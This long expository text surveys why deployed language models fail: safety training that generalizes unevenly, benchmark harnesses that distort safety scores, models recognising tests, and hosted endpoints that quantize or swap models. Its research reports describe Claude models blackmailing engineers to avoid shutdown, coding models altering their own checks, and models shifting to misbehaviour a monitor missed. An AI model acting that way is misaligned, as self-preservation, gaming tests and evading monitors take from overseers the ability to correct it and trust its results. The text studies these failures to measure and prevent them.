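Developers first train a language model on a wide range of text, then use a much smaller set of examples to teach it to decline harmful requests and act responsibly. The first stage gives the model abilities in languages, formats and situations that the second may not cover. This can lead to mismatched generalization, in which the model is competent on some inputs where its safety training has little effect. The gap can be wider in a more capable model if its abilities extend to more inputs while the safety examples stay the same.

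What a model does in that gap depends on what the rest of its training made likely. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. They considered three explanations:

- Training meant to make the models well behaved had rewarded such behaviour by accident.
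- Training in other skills had generalized badly.
- Safety training had left these situations uncovered, so the models fell back on what their initial training had taught them to expect of an AI in a dramatic story.

The researchers now think the models misbehaved largely because almost all of their safety training consisted of chats, while the test scenarios had them act through tools. In a related scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which suggests that the effect of the safety training depended partly on the name.

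Changing the models' expectations also helped. Extra training on stories about admirable AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should behave, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This doesn't show what caused the blackmail, because a remedy can work without removing the original cause. The reinforcement learning stage offers better evidence. If it had taught the model to misbehave, misbehaviour should have increased during that stage, but it decreased, even without the extra documents.

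Adding safety examples doesn't necessarily close the gap. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted temptations very like those in the tests reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Training on conversations in which the model gives a user carefully reasoned advice about an ethical dilemma cut it to about 1% with a tenth as much text, and also led to better results on a broader assessment. These conversations were less like the tests but generalized better, probably because they taught the reasons for good behaviour as well as the behaviour.

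Training a model for something else can also weaken a safeguard. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models separately on 50 examples of each of 24 traits and measured how training for one trait affected the others. Training for cooperation increased compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 standard deviations on their scale. Such effects are hard to predict. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the direction of change correctly only 64% of the time, and its best forecasts had a correlation of about 0.35 with the results. The effects of the same training on other models were a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.71.

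### Telling the failures apart

The main questions are whether competent action continues and, if so, what it achieves.

| Failure | Competent action? | What it achieves | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | No | Nothing in particular | Training in the missing skill |
| Goal | Yes | A substitute that matched the intended goal in training | Training cases where the two goals differ |
| Safeguard | Yes | Something the safety training should have prevented | Safety training that extends to such inputs |

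A success rate alone isn't enough to answer these questions. In a later experiment, also titled *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that had trained with the coin always on the right still got a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than a baseline agent's 55.50%. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and often just ran into it on the way.

Repeating the same input gives more information. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into bias, which is consistent, and variance, which changes from run to run:

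error = bias² + variance

They call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". Suppose the clinic sends an emergency message to its model 100 times. If the model always answers ROUTINE, error-incoherence is 0. If it answers correctly 90 times and splits the other ten evenly between TODAY and ROUTINE, error-incoherence measured with squared error is about 93%.

The errors of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they mostly used standard benchmarks rather than inputs designed to separate an intended goal from a substitute, so their results are only indirect evidence about goal misgeneralization.

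A consistent error doesn't prove that a model is pursuing a goal either, because a model that can't read messages might always answer ROUTINE. The next step is to name a likely substitute goal and measure how well the model achieves it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this for Keys and Chests by counting the keys agents carry in levels with at most three reachable chests. An agent with more than three keys is still good at finding them, so a low score doesn't mean it has lost the ability to play.

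Moving the suspected cue is a stronger test. Mishra and colleagues gave their models a choice between a harmful option and honest work. The Qwen2.5-1.5B model with a habit of choosing A picked the harmful option 84% of the time when it was option A, and never when the same words were option B. The test used only one prompt, but it rules out a preference for the harmful text itself.

Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test that compares how probable a path is if the agent is heading for some goal with how probable it is if the agent is following an unoptimized program. In a small grid, the test assigned a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour to a path that led to the goal's old position, and 7% to a path that broke down when the starting point moved. The calculation needs a list of possible goals, which makes it impractical for anything as open-ended as a language model.

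If the clinic suspects a safeguard failure, it can make the same request in a form that the safety training covered. If the assistant refuses to help a patient raise a sedative dose but explains to the carer how to do it, it has the ability in both cases, but the safeguard worked only on the patient's request.

### Is every deployment failure a distribution shift?

One argument is that distribution shift causes all of these failures. A developer would not have released a model that behaved badly in training, so the model must have behaved well there. If it now behaves badly with the same weights, its inputs must have changed.

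Even if the premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. A model that gives a dangerous reply once in 100,000 requests has a 99% chance of giving none in 1,000 tests. On the same mix of inputs, it will give about ten dangerous replies in its first million uses. The argument also covers only the model's replies, whereas the clinic's failure was caused by a faulty label search, without any new input.

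"Shift" can also be defined so broadly that it explains nothing. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) illustrates this with an invented word, "saferous". A response is saferous if it is safe while a certain condition holds and dangerous otherwise. The condition can be anything that held throughout training and no longer holds in use, such as the date being before 2026. Every safe response in training was also saferous, so the data fit "be safe" and "be saferous" equally well. Some such condition nearly always exists, so one can find a shift behind almost any failure. A particular shift explains a failure only if reversing it restores good behaviour, as switching the label does for Barzdukas and colleagues' model.

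The more important reply is that the model may not have behaved well in training. In *My understanding of the alignment problem*, Dewey distinguishes distribution shift from "evaluation breakdown", in which bad behaviour was already present but the people or software grading the model failed to recognise it. A commenter, Richard, objects that Dewey defines distribution shift so broadly that every catastrophe counts as one, since the agent caused none in training. That is true of the catastrophe itself, but the behaviour that leads to it may already have been present in training.

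Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models text versions of simple safety games, with a visible reward and a hidden measure of safety. The models scored well on the reward and poorly on safety, and reinforcement learning widened the gap. ICLR Blogposts' *Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs* describes coding models that, during training, altered the functions meant to check their work. When developers penalized the misbehaviour they could detect, models sometimes began misbehaving in ways the monitor missed. A training record with no detected misbehaviour may therefore reflect poor monitoring rather than good behaviour.

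Three observations would help to separate a shift from behaviour that went unnoticed:

| Observation | If a shift caused the failure | If it was present in training |
|---|---|---|
| Replay training inputs and grade the replies more carefully | Mostly good behaviour | The same bad behaviour |
| Score the bad behaviour with the training reward | Low score | High score |
| Train on the new inputs with the same reward | The behaviour fades | It persists or grows |

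The replay is the most direct test, but it requires access to the training inputs and a grader good enough to catch what the original one missed. The reward test works well in CoinRun, where running past the coin earns nothing. It is less reliable when the reward comes from another model, because that model can fail on new inputs too. Kutasov and colleagues believe that the model they used to score Claude's replies was a poor judge of behaviour in the blackmail scenarios. A high score for blackmail there could mean that the reward had always favoured such behaviour, or that the scoring model was failing on unfamiliar inputs. Retraining with the same scores would not show which explanation is right.

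Sometimes the records needed to identify what failed are missing. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on people's ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that few such questions came up in training, so giving an informative answer had nearly always been the right thing to do. If so, this is goal misgeneralization, though one could equally call it a gap in the safety training. But the raters were told to put helpfulness above harmlessness. If they had preferred answers like this one, the behaviour came from the ratings and not from a shift in inputs. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that ratings of such answers were quite inconsistent, and Shah and colleagues leave the case open.

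## When a test dataset calls the model

Testing a model is also a way of using it. A benchmark is a set of questions with a rule for grading the answers, and running one calls the model just as the clinic's website does.

Suppose the clinic tests its triage assistant before launch by rewriting the asthma message as an exam question with four options and adding "Answer with one letter". A short program then finds the letter in the reply and compares it with a doctor's choice, and no patient reads the reply. Each of these differences from the real service can cause failures that wouldn't occur with patients or hide failures that would.

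### What a benchmark adds

Answer options give the model information. It may be able to rule out three bad options without being able to produce the good one, and the test then hides that weakness. A tempting wrong option can also lead it into a mistake it would not have made on its own. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) cites earlier work in which reordering the options alone changed accuracy by 13 to 75%.

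The wording around the question also affects the answer. In BBQ, a test of social bias, a model reads a short passage about some people and answers a question about them. Sometimes the passage doesn't contain the answer, and the unbiased reply is to say so. Gringras ran BBQ through four-call chains that differed only in how insistently the prompts told the model to look for bias. Mistral Large 2 was right 89.3% of the time with the mildest prompts and 66.7% with the most insistent ones. Most of the drop in accuracy was on questions whose passage did contain the answer. Across six models, the share of these questions answered "unknown" rose from 9.4% with a plain prompt to 31.6% with the most insistent instructions.

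A test also has to specify settings such as whether the model reasons before it answers. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned the small model Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers to safety questions looked no worse than those of a copy trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same fine-tuned models gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew. A clinic that tested such a model with reasoning on, then turned reasoning off to save money, could miss this decline.

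Then a program has to find the answer in the reply. Gringras found that a faulty search pattern had created a false gap of 48 percentage points in one set of scores, and that a missing formatting step had produced a score of 0% in another. Both errors were found only when someone compared the raw replies with their scores. The tester also has to decide whether to count replies with no readable answer as failures or leave them out. In one harness, that choice moved Claude Opus 4.6's score on multiple-choice questions from 69.8% to 74.0%.

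Testing without a user can also create failures, because nobody is there to answer the model's questions. Gringras examined 32 cases in which a model chose the right option on a knowledge test but failed the same question without options. In some of these failures, the model had asked for missing information that a real person might have supplied. Testing without a user also hides some failures, such as when the patient acted on the wrong half of good advice.

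### Six models in four settings

Developers usually publish safety scores for a model that receives a question and answers it directly. Gringras wanted to know whether those scores still hold when a harness surrounds the model, and preregistered the main study, which means publishing the hypotheses and the analysis plan before collecting data. It covered six models in their February 2026 versions: DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They answered questions from four benchmarks:

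- BBQ (800 questions).
- TruthfulQA (817 questions), which invites models to repeat popular misconceptions.
- A sycophancy test (500 questions), in which a user reveals an opinion and the safe answer is the one that resists it.
- XSTest and OR-Bench (500 requests together), which check that a model refuses harmful requests but not harmless ones that sound dangerous.

The first three are multiple choice, and a program extracted the answer letters. For the last, another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether each reply was a refusal.

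Every model answered the questions directly and through three harnesses. ReAct lets the model alternate between reasoning and simple tools such as a calculator. The critic harness has a second copy of the model review the answer, which the first copy may then revise. Map-reduce has the model split the question into parts, answer them separately and combine the results.

Over 60,112 scored replies, the share of safe answers was 75.9% for direct calls, 75.1% for ReAct, 75.0% for the critic and 68.6% for map-reduce. ReAct and the critic stayed within two points of direct calls, a margin Gringras had set in advance as negligible. Map-reduce lowered measured safety by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14. The test software was built mainly with Opus 4.6, which might have favoured that model, but map-reduce still lowered measured safety by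 5.6 points when Opus was excluded.

These totals depend on the mix of questions, just as the error rate did in the example of easy and hard cases. Under map-reduce, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 19.3 points, the sycophancy score hardly moved, and the score on XSTest and OR-Bench rose by 8.4 points. A tester who used only XSTest and OR-Bench would have concluded that map-reduce makes models safer. The critic's average effect was small, but its effect within BBQ also depended on the type of question. Accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6% where the passage left the answer open, but fell from 84.9% to 67.9% where it gave the answer.

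### How map-reduce lost the answer options

Map-reduce works in three steps:

1. The model receives the whole question, including its options, and writes several sub-questions.
2. A separate call, or "worker", answers each sub-question without seeing the original.
3. A final call receives the original question, its options and the workers' answers, and chooses an option.

The answer options disappear between steps 1 and 2. Gringras recorded what each call received in 150 runs, some of them on questions that never had options. Signs of options appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs to step 1, but in none of the 150 inputs to the first worker, 3 of 148 to the second and 5 of 125 to the third. They appeared again in 75 of the 150 inputs to step 3.

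The workers therefore answer an open question, and the final call has to match their answers to options they never saw. In the clinic's exam question, a worker might be asked only whether an inhaler that helps for an hour is a bad sign. "Yes, she should be seen soon" is a reasonable answer, but "soon" could mean either an ambulance or an afternoon appointment.

To test this explanation, Gringras added the options to every worker's prompt, with a note to consider them, and reran 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA on five models.

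| Model | Safe answers, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

The last column is the number of safe answers regained divided by the number lost (29/32 for Opus). Losing the options seems to explain most of the damage for three of the models and none of it for Llama 4. The estimates are rough, particularly for GPT-5.2, whose confidence interval runs from 4 to 67%. The note to consider the options may also have helped independently.

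Longer reasoning does not explain the loss. When Gringras asked five models to reason at length about the intact question, their scores changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points. On the same questions, map-reduce lowered their scores by 5.5 to 30 points.

### Identical questions with and without options

If missing options were harmful in themselves, models should do worse on open questions. Gringras tested this in a separate experiment, whose design was fixed before data collection but not preregistered. Five of the models answered 220 questions both with options and in their own words, giving 4,400 answers.

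| Test | Multiple choice | Open answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Open answers scored about 5 to 20 points higher than multiple choice on all three safety tests. The format also changed which model scored best. GPT-5.2 resisted the user's opinion most often in multiple choice (57.1%, against 42.1% for Opus 4.6), but Opus scored higher in open answers (75.0%, against 60.0% for GPT-5.2).

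This makes the map-reduce result harder to explain, because the workers' questions were open-ended too. The results probably differ because models in this experiment always saw the whole question and could give their final answer in their own words, while map-reduce workers see only a fragment and their answers then have to be converted to a letter. Gringras did not test this explanation directly.

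The comparison also has a serious confound, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open ones. A lenient judge could produce the whole gap. On the sycophancy test, 66.3% of multiple-choice answers were sycophantic. If models were sycophantic just as often in open answers and the judge passed 30% of those sycophantic answers, the score would rise by 19.9 points, slightly more than the gap in the table.

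Some evidence counts against a lenient judge. An AI audit of 30 open BBQ answers found no lenient grading, and scores on MMLU fell, so the judge was not generous enough to raise every score. But each test had its own grading instructions, and a judge can be strict about history but lenient about flattery. The questions about AI were meant as a control, but there were only ten, and the confidence interval for their difference runs from −16 to +15 points. Blinded human grading would be a stronger check. Until someone does it, the 5 to 20 points measure the effect of changing the whole test procedure, not a change in how safe the models are.

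### Why Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 moved in opposite directions

Under map-reduce, the sycophancy score rose by an average of only 0.4 points across the five models with usable data. But on the same questions and through the same harness, Opus 4.6's score fell 16.8 points, from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's rose 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%. This is an interaction between the weights and the deployment context, which neither the average nor a test of one model would have revealed.

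A possible cause is what each model wrote in its sub-questions. The sycophancy questions describe the user, and Gringras searched the sub-questions for the user's politics, values or stated opinions. At least one of these appeared in 50.4% of Opus's sets of sub-questions and 25.8% of Llama's. Llama resisted the user's view 35.8% of the time when none appeared and 12.4% when at least one did. Opus resisted it 46.0% and 18.7% of the time, respectively. Splitting the question may therefore have kept the opinion that usually swayed Llama from reaching its workers, while Opus more often passed the opinion on.

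This analysis was exploratory, and the questions that leak an opinion may be the ones on which models are most sycophantic anyway. DeepSeek also fits the explanation poorly, since it passed on such details most often, in 58.0% of sets, but lost only 4.2 points.

### What a different scoring rule would have found

An earlier version of the study detected refusals by searching for keywords. The keyword labels agreed poorly with those of the language-model judge. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.35, where 1 is full agreement.

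Gringras compared five exploratory findings under both rules, and only one came through more or less intact: map-reduce reduced unnecessary refusals by 15.3 points according to the keywords and 13.7 according to the judge. The other four changed:

- A 28.6-point collapse in agreement shrank to zero.
- A 14.2-point fall for DeepSeek on borderline requests became a 3.6-point rise.
- The rate at which sub-calls leaked information dropped from 39.3% to 4.4%.
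- A division of the models into three types of safety behaviour held up only for clear-cut requests.

The keyword rule tended to misclassify an agent's long-winded reasoning as partial compliance, so it flagged problems where a harness had only made the model wordier.

The judge's labels are better, but they aren't ground truth either. Opus 4.6 gave the same label as the judge for 94.7% of the replies used to check the judge. In a smaller check with GPT-5.2, kappa was 0.93 or higher on BBQ and TruthfulQA but only 0.49 on the refusal benchmark.

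### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, whether or not it acts on this. A model can pick up on differences between test questions and real ones. For example, medical exam questions are tidy and complete and often end with an instruction to answer with a letter, while patients misspell words and leave out their age. Researchers measure evaluation awareness by asking the model whether it is being tested, by reading its internal activations, or by counting how often it mentions being tested without being asked.

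*Asking* is the approach of Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and had 12 models classify them. Each model answers up to K = 5 questions about a transcript, such as whether it came from a benchmark or whether a wrong answer would have hurt anyone. If v_k is 1 when the answer to question k points to a test and 0 otherwise, the transcript's score is

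P(eval) = (1/K) Σ v_k

The researchers summarise the scores as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5, and separating the two perfectly gives 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

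These figures depend on details that earlier work had overlooked. Questions that draw out one model's ability can work badly for another, so Li and colleagues chose the best set for each model. Using a fixed set instead lowered AUROC by up to 0.08. The wording of a question can even reverse the result. On the same coding and office tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motive behind the exchange, but nearly always did when asked where the exchange came from.

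The model that wrote a transcript also affects how much the transcript looks like real use. In one experiment, all six models rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and differences between the models that wrote the transcripts accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores. If most of the real conversations in a test set came from Claude, other models would look better at spotting tests than they are. Li and colleagues recommend using real conversations from the same model family as the model under test, or applying a statistical correction.

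Asking a model whether it is being tested suggests that it might be, and the model may not answer honestly. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, but this holds only if the models answer honestly.

*Probes* read a model's activations instead of asking it questions, like the classifiers in the triage experiments. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built probes for six open models from 16 pairs of prompts that presented a task as coming from a real user or from an evaluator. At the best layer, every probe distinguished benchmark questions from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7.

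But a probe may be detecting exam-style formatting instead of whether the model is being tested. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) varied format and purpose separately and found that probes trained in the usual way mostly tracked format. The same thing happens when researchers ask models directly whether a transcript is from a test, as *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) did with open models. Gemma 2 9B labelled anything that looked like a benchmark as a test, so its AUROC fell from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts to 0.508 when format no longer revealed the answer.

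*Spontaneous remarks* are the easiest to collect. A second model reads the first one's reasoning and flags statements such as "this is probably a test". The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) finds similar rates of such remarks in safety tests and deployment traffic, except in tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. By contrast, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that OpenAI found such remarks roughly 100 to 1,000 times more common in traditional alignment tests than in real traffic.

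If a model rarely remarks that it is being tested, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, but the rate of spontaneous remarks fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Someone who counted only remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware.

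The methods also disagree about individual prompts. Heidari and colleagues found almost no relation between a probe's score for a prompt and whether the model mentioned a test. Donnelly and colleagues examined whether probes can detect awareness that a model doesn't mention. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a special symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning, and then tried to predict the symbol from the model's activations. Their best linear probe reached a median AUROC of 0.66 across four sets of prompts, and the best result from any method was 0.72. The symbol is an imperfect label, since the model added it on nearly every MMLU question but on only 5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test. Still, these methods cannot yet reliably show that a model has not noticed a test.

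### Does awareness change behaviour?

If models behave better when they recognise a test, safety scores will be too high. The evidence that they do is mixed.

Some evidence comes from directly changing a model's awareness that it is being tested. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), Abdelnabi and Salem adjusted the activations of three models while they answered. For QwQ, this lowered the rate of test awareness on HarmBench from 22.9% to zero or raised it to 54.7%. Safety-relevant behaviour also changed, though Donnelly and colleagues note that the size and direction of the effect varied between models. They also describe an experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions.

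Nayan and colleagues changed the prompt instead. They gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests, some with an added sentence about the situation. Models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the reply, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. Perhaps both sentences lowered compliance by making the request look more serious, rather than the first one prompting good behaviour for an examiner. The effects also depended on the scoring rule. Of 140 comparisons between a model's replies with and without an added sentence, 21 were significant when a language model judged the replies, but only one was significant with keyword scoring.

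Other studies find little effect. Donnelly and colleagues cite Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026), who added or removed statements about being tested in the reasoning of open models and found at most small changes in the models' answers. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) compares cues that come from a user with cues that come from a tool. Excluding every reply that mentioned a test did not eliminate the difference between the two. Kaplan found as much harm from the bad medical training on the questions that looked most like tests as on the others, but could not rule out an effect.

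Part of the disagreement may come from differences in the purpose a model attributes to the test. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B complied with harmful requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its abilities than when it described a test of its safety. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the two kinds of remark could have large, opposite effects that nearly cancel when averaged. Some experiments also insert a sentence into the reasoning, which may have little effect if the model had already recognised the test, while others change activations, which may alter more than awareness.

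If the clinic's assistant gives safer advice in the exam than to patients, the reason is hard to identify. The exam wording may be easier to understand, or the model may be more careful because it has recognised a test. To separate these explanations, the clinic could write each case both as an exam question and as a patient's message, then present both versions in a setting that suggests a test and in one that suggests live use. Format is the more likely cause if the exam wording gets safer advice than the patient's message in both settings, while awareness is more likely if both wordings get safer advice in the test setting than in the live one.

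## When a hosted endpoint serves the model

Suppose the clinic's assistant passes its exam and starts answering patients. The clinic has no computers that could run a large model, so it rents one through an endpoint. The contract names a model, but that doesn't fully specify the endpoint. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026), a benchmark of live endpoints, identifies each one by its provider, model, product variant, numerical precision, decoding method (how it picks each next word) and region. Two endpoints can offer the same model and differ in the other five attributes.

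### What a model's name leaves open

| Part of the service | What it does | What could go wrong at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision | Sets how finely the computer rounds the model's numbers | Rounding tips a close call from TODAY to ROUTINE |
| Chat template | Marks where each speaker's text begins and ends | The model confuses the clinic's instructions with the patient's message |
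| Tokenizer | Splits text into tokens, the words and word fragments a model reads | A mismatched version garbles the name of a drug |
| Sampling settings | Control how randomly the model picks each token | The same message gets TODAY once and ROUTINE the next time |
| Context limit | Caps how much text the model can use at once | The service drops the first symptoms from a long conversation |
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions before the user's message | The model brings up a subject nobody asked about |
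| Routing | Chooses which copy of the model answers | A few patients reach a badly configured copy |
| Updates | Replace the model or its settings under the same name | Advice that passed last month's test changes overnight |

Developers often release weights in a 16-bit format called bf16. Providers can save money on running the model by quantizing the weights, which means storing them in fewer bits, such as 8 (fp8) or 4, but this rounds the numbers more coarsely.

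Endpoints serving the same model also differ in how long an input they can handle accurately. Gao and colleagues compared 19 endpoints for gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. The longest input on which an endpoint stayed at least 90% accurate ranged from 90,000 to 130,000 tokens.

### From honest differences to substitution

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, divide providers' deviations into five classes, from the most innocent to the most adversarial:

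- Operational deviation: the provider runs the right weights but uses different software, for example to split text into tokens or process requests in batches.
- Undisclosed quantization: the provider lowers the precision without making this clear.
- Intermittent degradation: most requests reach a faithful copy, but some reach a badly altered one.
- Substitution: the provider runs another model and may still return the requested name with each reply.
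- Selective routing: the provider guesses which requests come from auditors, sends those to the faithful model and sends the rest to a cheaper one.

A customer sees only the reply and any labels the provider attaches, so showing that an endpoint deviates is much easier than showing which class the deviation belongs to. Wu and colleagues tested six third-party endpoints for a DeepSeek model against DeepSeek's own. They sent each endpoint the same 12 prompts many times, counted the answers and compared the counts with the official probabilities. The average divergence was about zero for the official endpoint and between 0.12 and 0.57 for the other six. All six differences were statistically significant, but they could have come from any of the five classes.

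Rare lapses may not show up in an average, so the researchers also generated 20 long replies per endpoint and looked at the worst. DigitalOcean had one of the lowest average divergences of the six endpoints but the most extreme single reply. On Terminal-Bench, which tests agents at a command line, its pass rate was 82.6% on the quarter of tasks that relied on the endpoint least and 13.6% on the quarter that relied on it most. Rare lapses might explain part of this drop, since they have more chances to spoil a long task. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because long tasks tend to be harder on any endpoint and DigitalOcean's gap to the comparison did not grow steadily with length.

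A provider may also replace the model on only some requests. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, estimate that share, ε, by asking an endpoint for random numbers, since each model has its own biases in choosing them. Let α be how often the genuine model gives an untypical answer, q how often the substitute does, and f how often the endpoint does. Then

f = (1 − ε)α + εq, so ε = (f − α) / (q − α)

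If a test flags 2% of requests served by the claimed model, 50% of those served by a substitute and 16.4% of all requests, the provider is replacing the model on 30% of requests. The auditor needs samples from the substitute to know the 50% rate, and without them can calculate only a lower bound for the share of requests on which the model is replaced. When the researchers compared providers that claimed to serve the same model, their method flagged 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute this to quantization and differences in low-level code, not to dishonesty.

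### Measuring fidelity

*Token Arena* scores an endpoint's fidelity by comparing the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens with those of a reference endpoint, ideally the developer's own:

F = 100 × (1 − D/Z)

D is the symmetrized Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and increases as they become more different. Z is a constant that sets the scale. Gao and colleagues label an endpoint "faithful" at 99.5 or above, "drifted" from 95 up to 99.5, and "quantized or modified" below 95.

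Suppose only two tokens are possible. The reference gives TODAY a probability of 0.8 and ROUTINE 0.2, and the clinic's endpoint gives them 0.7 and 0.3. KL divergence depends on which set of probabilities comes first:

- KL(endpoint, reference) = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.8) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.028
- KL(reference, endpoint) = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) = 0.026

Averaging the two gives D = 0.027. With Z = 1, F is 97.3 and the endpoint counts as "drifted". With Z = 0.5, F would be 94.6 and the label "quantized or modified", and with Z = 10, F would be 99.7 and the label "faithful". The labels therefore depend heavily on Z, which Gao and colleagues calibrate on separate data. The real score covers 1,024 prompts, while this example uses a single choice between two tokens.

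How much this drift matters to patients depends on the sampling settings. At temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token, both endpoints return TODAY every time. At temperature one, where the model samples from the unmodified probabilities, the clinic's endpoint returns ROUTINE three times in ten instead of two.

Endpoints with lower fidelity scores also gave worse answers. Among the 19 gpt-oss-120B endpoints, the 13 that ran in bf16 had an average fidelity of 99.7, and the six in fp8 averaged 92.1. The fp8 endpoints scored 5.5 points lower on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and 9.0 points lower on the harder AIME 2025 competition. Quick tests in the style of MMLU showed no gap, so a clinic that checked its endpoint with easy questions could miss the drop in accuracy. The paper gives two figures for the largest gap on AIME. Scores in its table range from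 41.5% to 51.0%, a gap of 9.5 points, but elsewhere it reports a gap of 12.5.

### Five providers of Llama 3.1 8B

A more direct check is to rerun a provider's replies on a trusted copy of the model. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, did this for five public endpoints serving Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. They sent each provider 2,000 prompts at temperature zero, then measured how far each token in the reply fell short of the one their own bf16 copy preferred:

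score = (reference's score for its own top token) − (reference's score for the provider's token)

The result is zero when the tokens match. If the reference gives TODAY 5.0 and ROUTINE 4.8, a provider that picked ROUTINE gets 0.2, which could be a rounding difference. A provider that picked a nonsense token scored at −3 gets 8, before the researchers cap extreme values.

Small mismatches occur even when nothing is wrong. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on how busy the server is. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different replies. They also scored their own copies of Llama at several levels of precision to see how much divergence to expect.

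Groq's and SiliconFlow's scores fit their advertised precision. Groq's fell between the scores of the bf16 copy and a copy that stored only its intermediate results in 8 bits, and SiliconFlow's was close to the fp8 copy's. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older Llama chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their divergence. The researchers therefore treat a high score as evidence of a different specification, not of a worse model.

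The choice of reference matters for the same reason. *Token Arena* uses a Cerebras endpoint as its reference for gpt-oss-120B, although Cerebras was among the providers that diverged in the Llama audit. That audit tested a different model on a different date, so it doesn't invalidate the benchmark's scores, but the scores measure closeness to Cerebras, not to a neutral standard.

The same weights can produce different enough replies in two common software packages that the difference looks like a fault. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, replies from one package diverged from the reference about as much as replies from a copy with 8-bit intermediate results. A customer has to decide how much divergence to tolerate, and a clinic could reasonably tolerate less than an advertising agency.

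### The right model with the wrong behaviour

Some services resell access to models such as GPT-5 in countries where the developer doesn't offer it, and do not document where their replies come from. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these services shadow APIs. The researchers found 17 shadow APIs used across 187 research papers and audited three, testing eight models on each. Of these 24 endpoints, 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares an endpoint's replies to set questions with those of known models. On endpoints the researchers had set up themselves, the test wrongly flagged 3% of cases where the endpoint served the model it claimed to, so false alarms are unlikely to explain many of the 11 failures.

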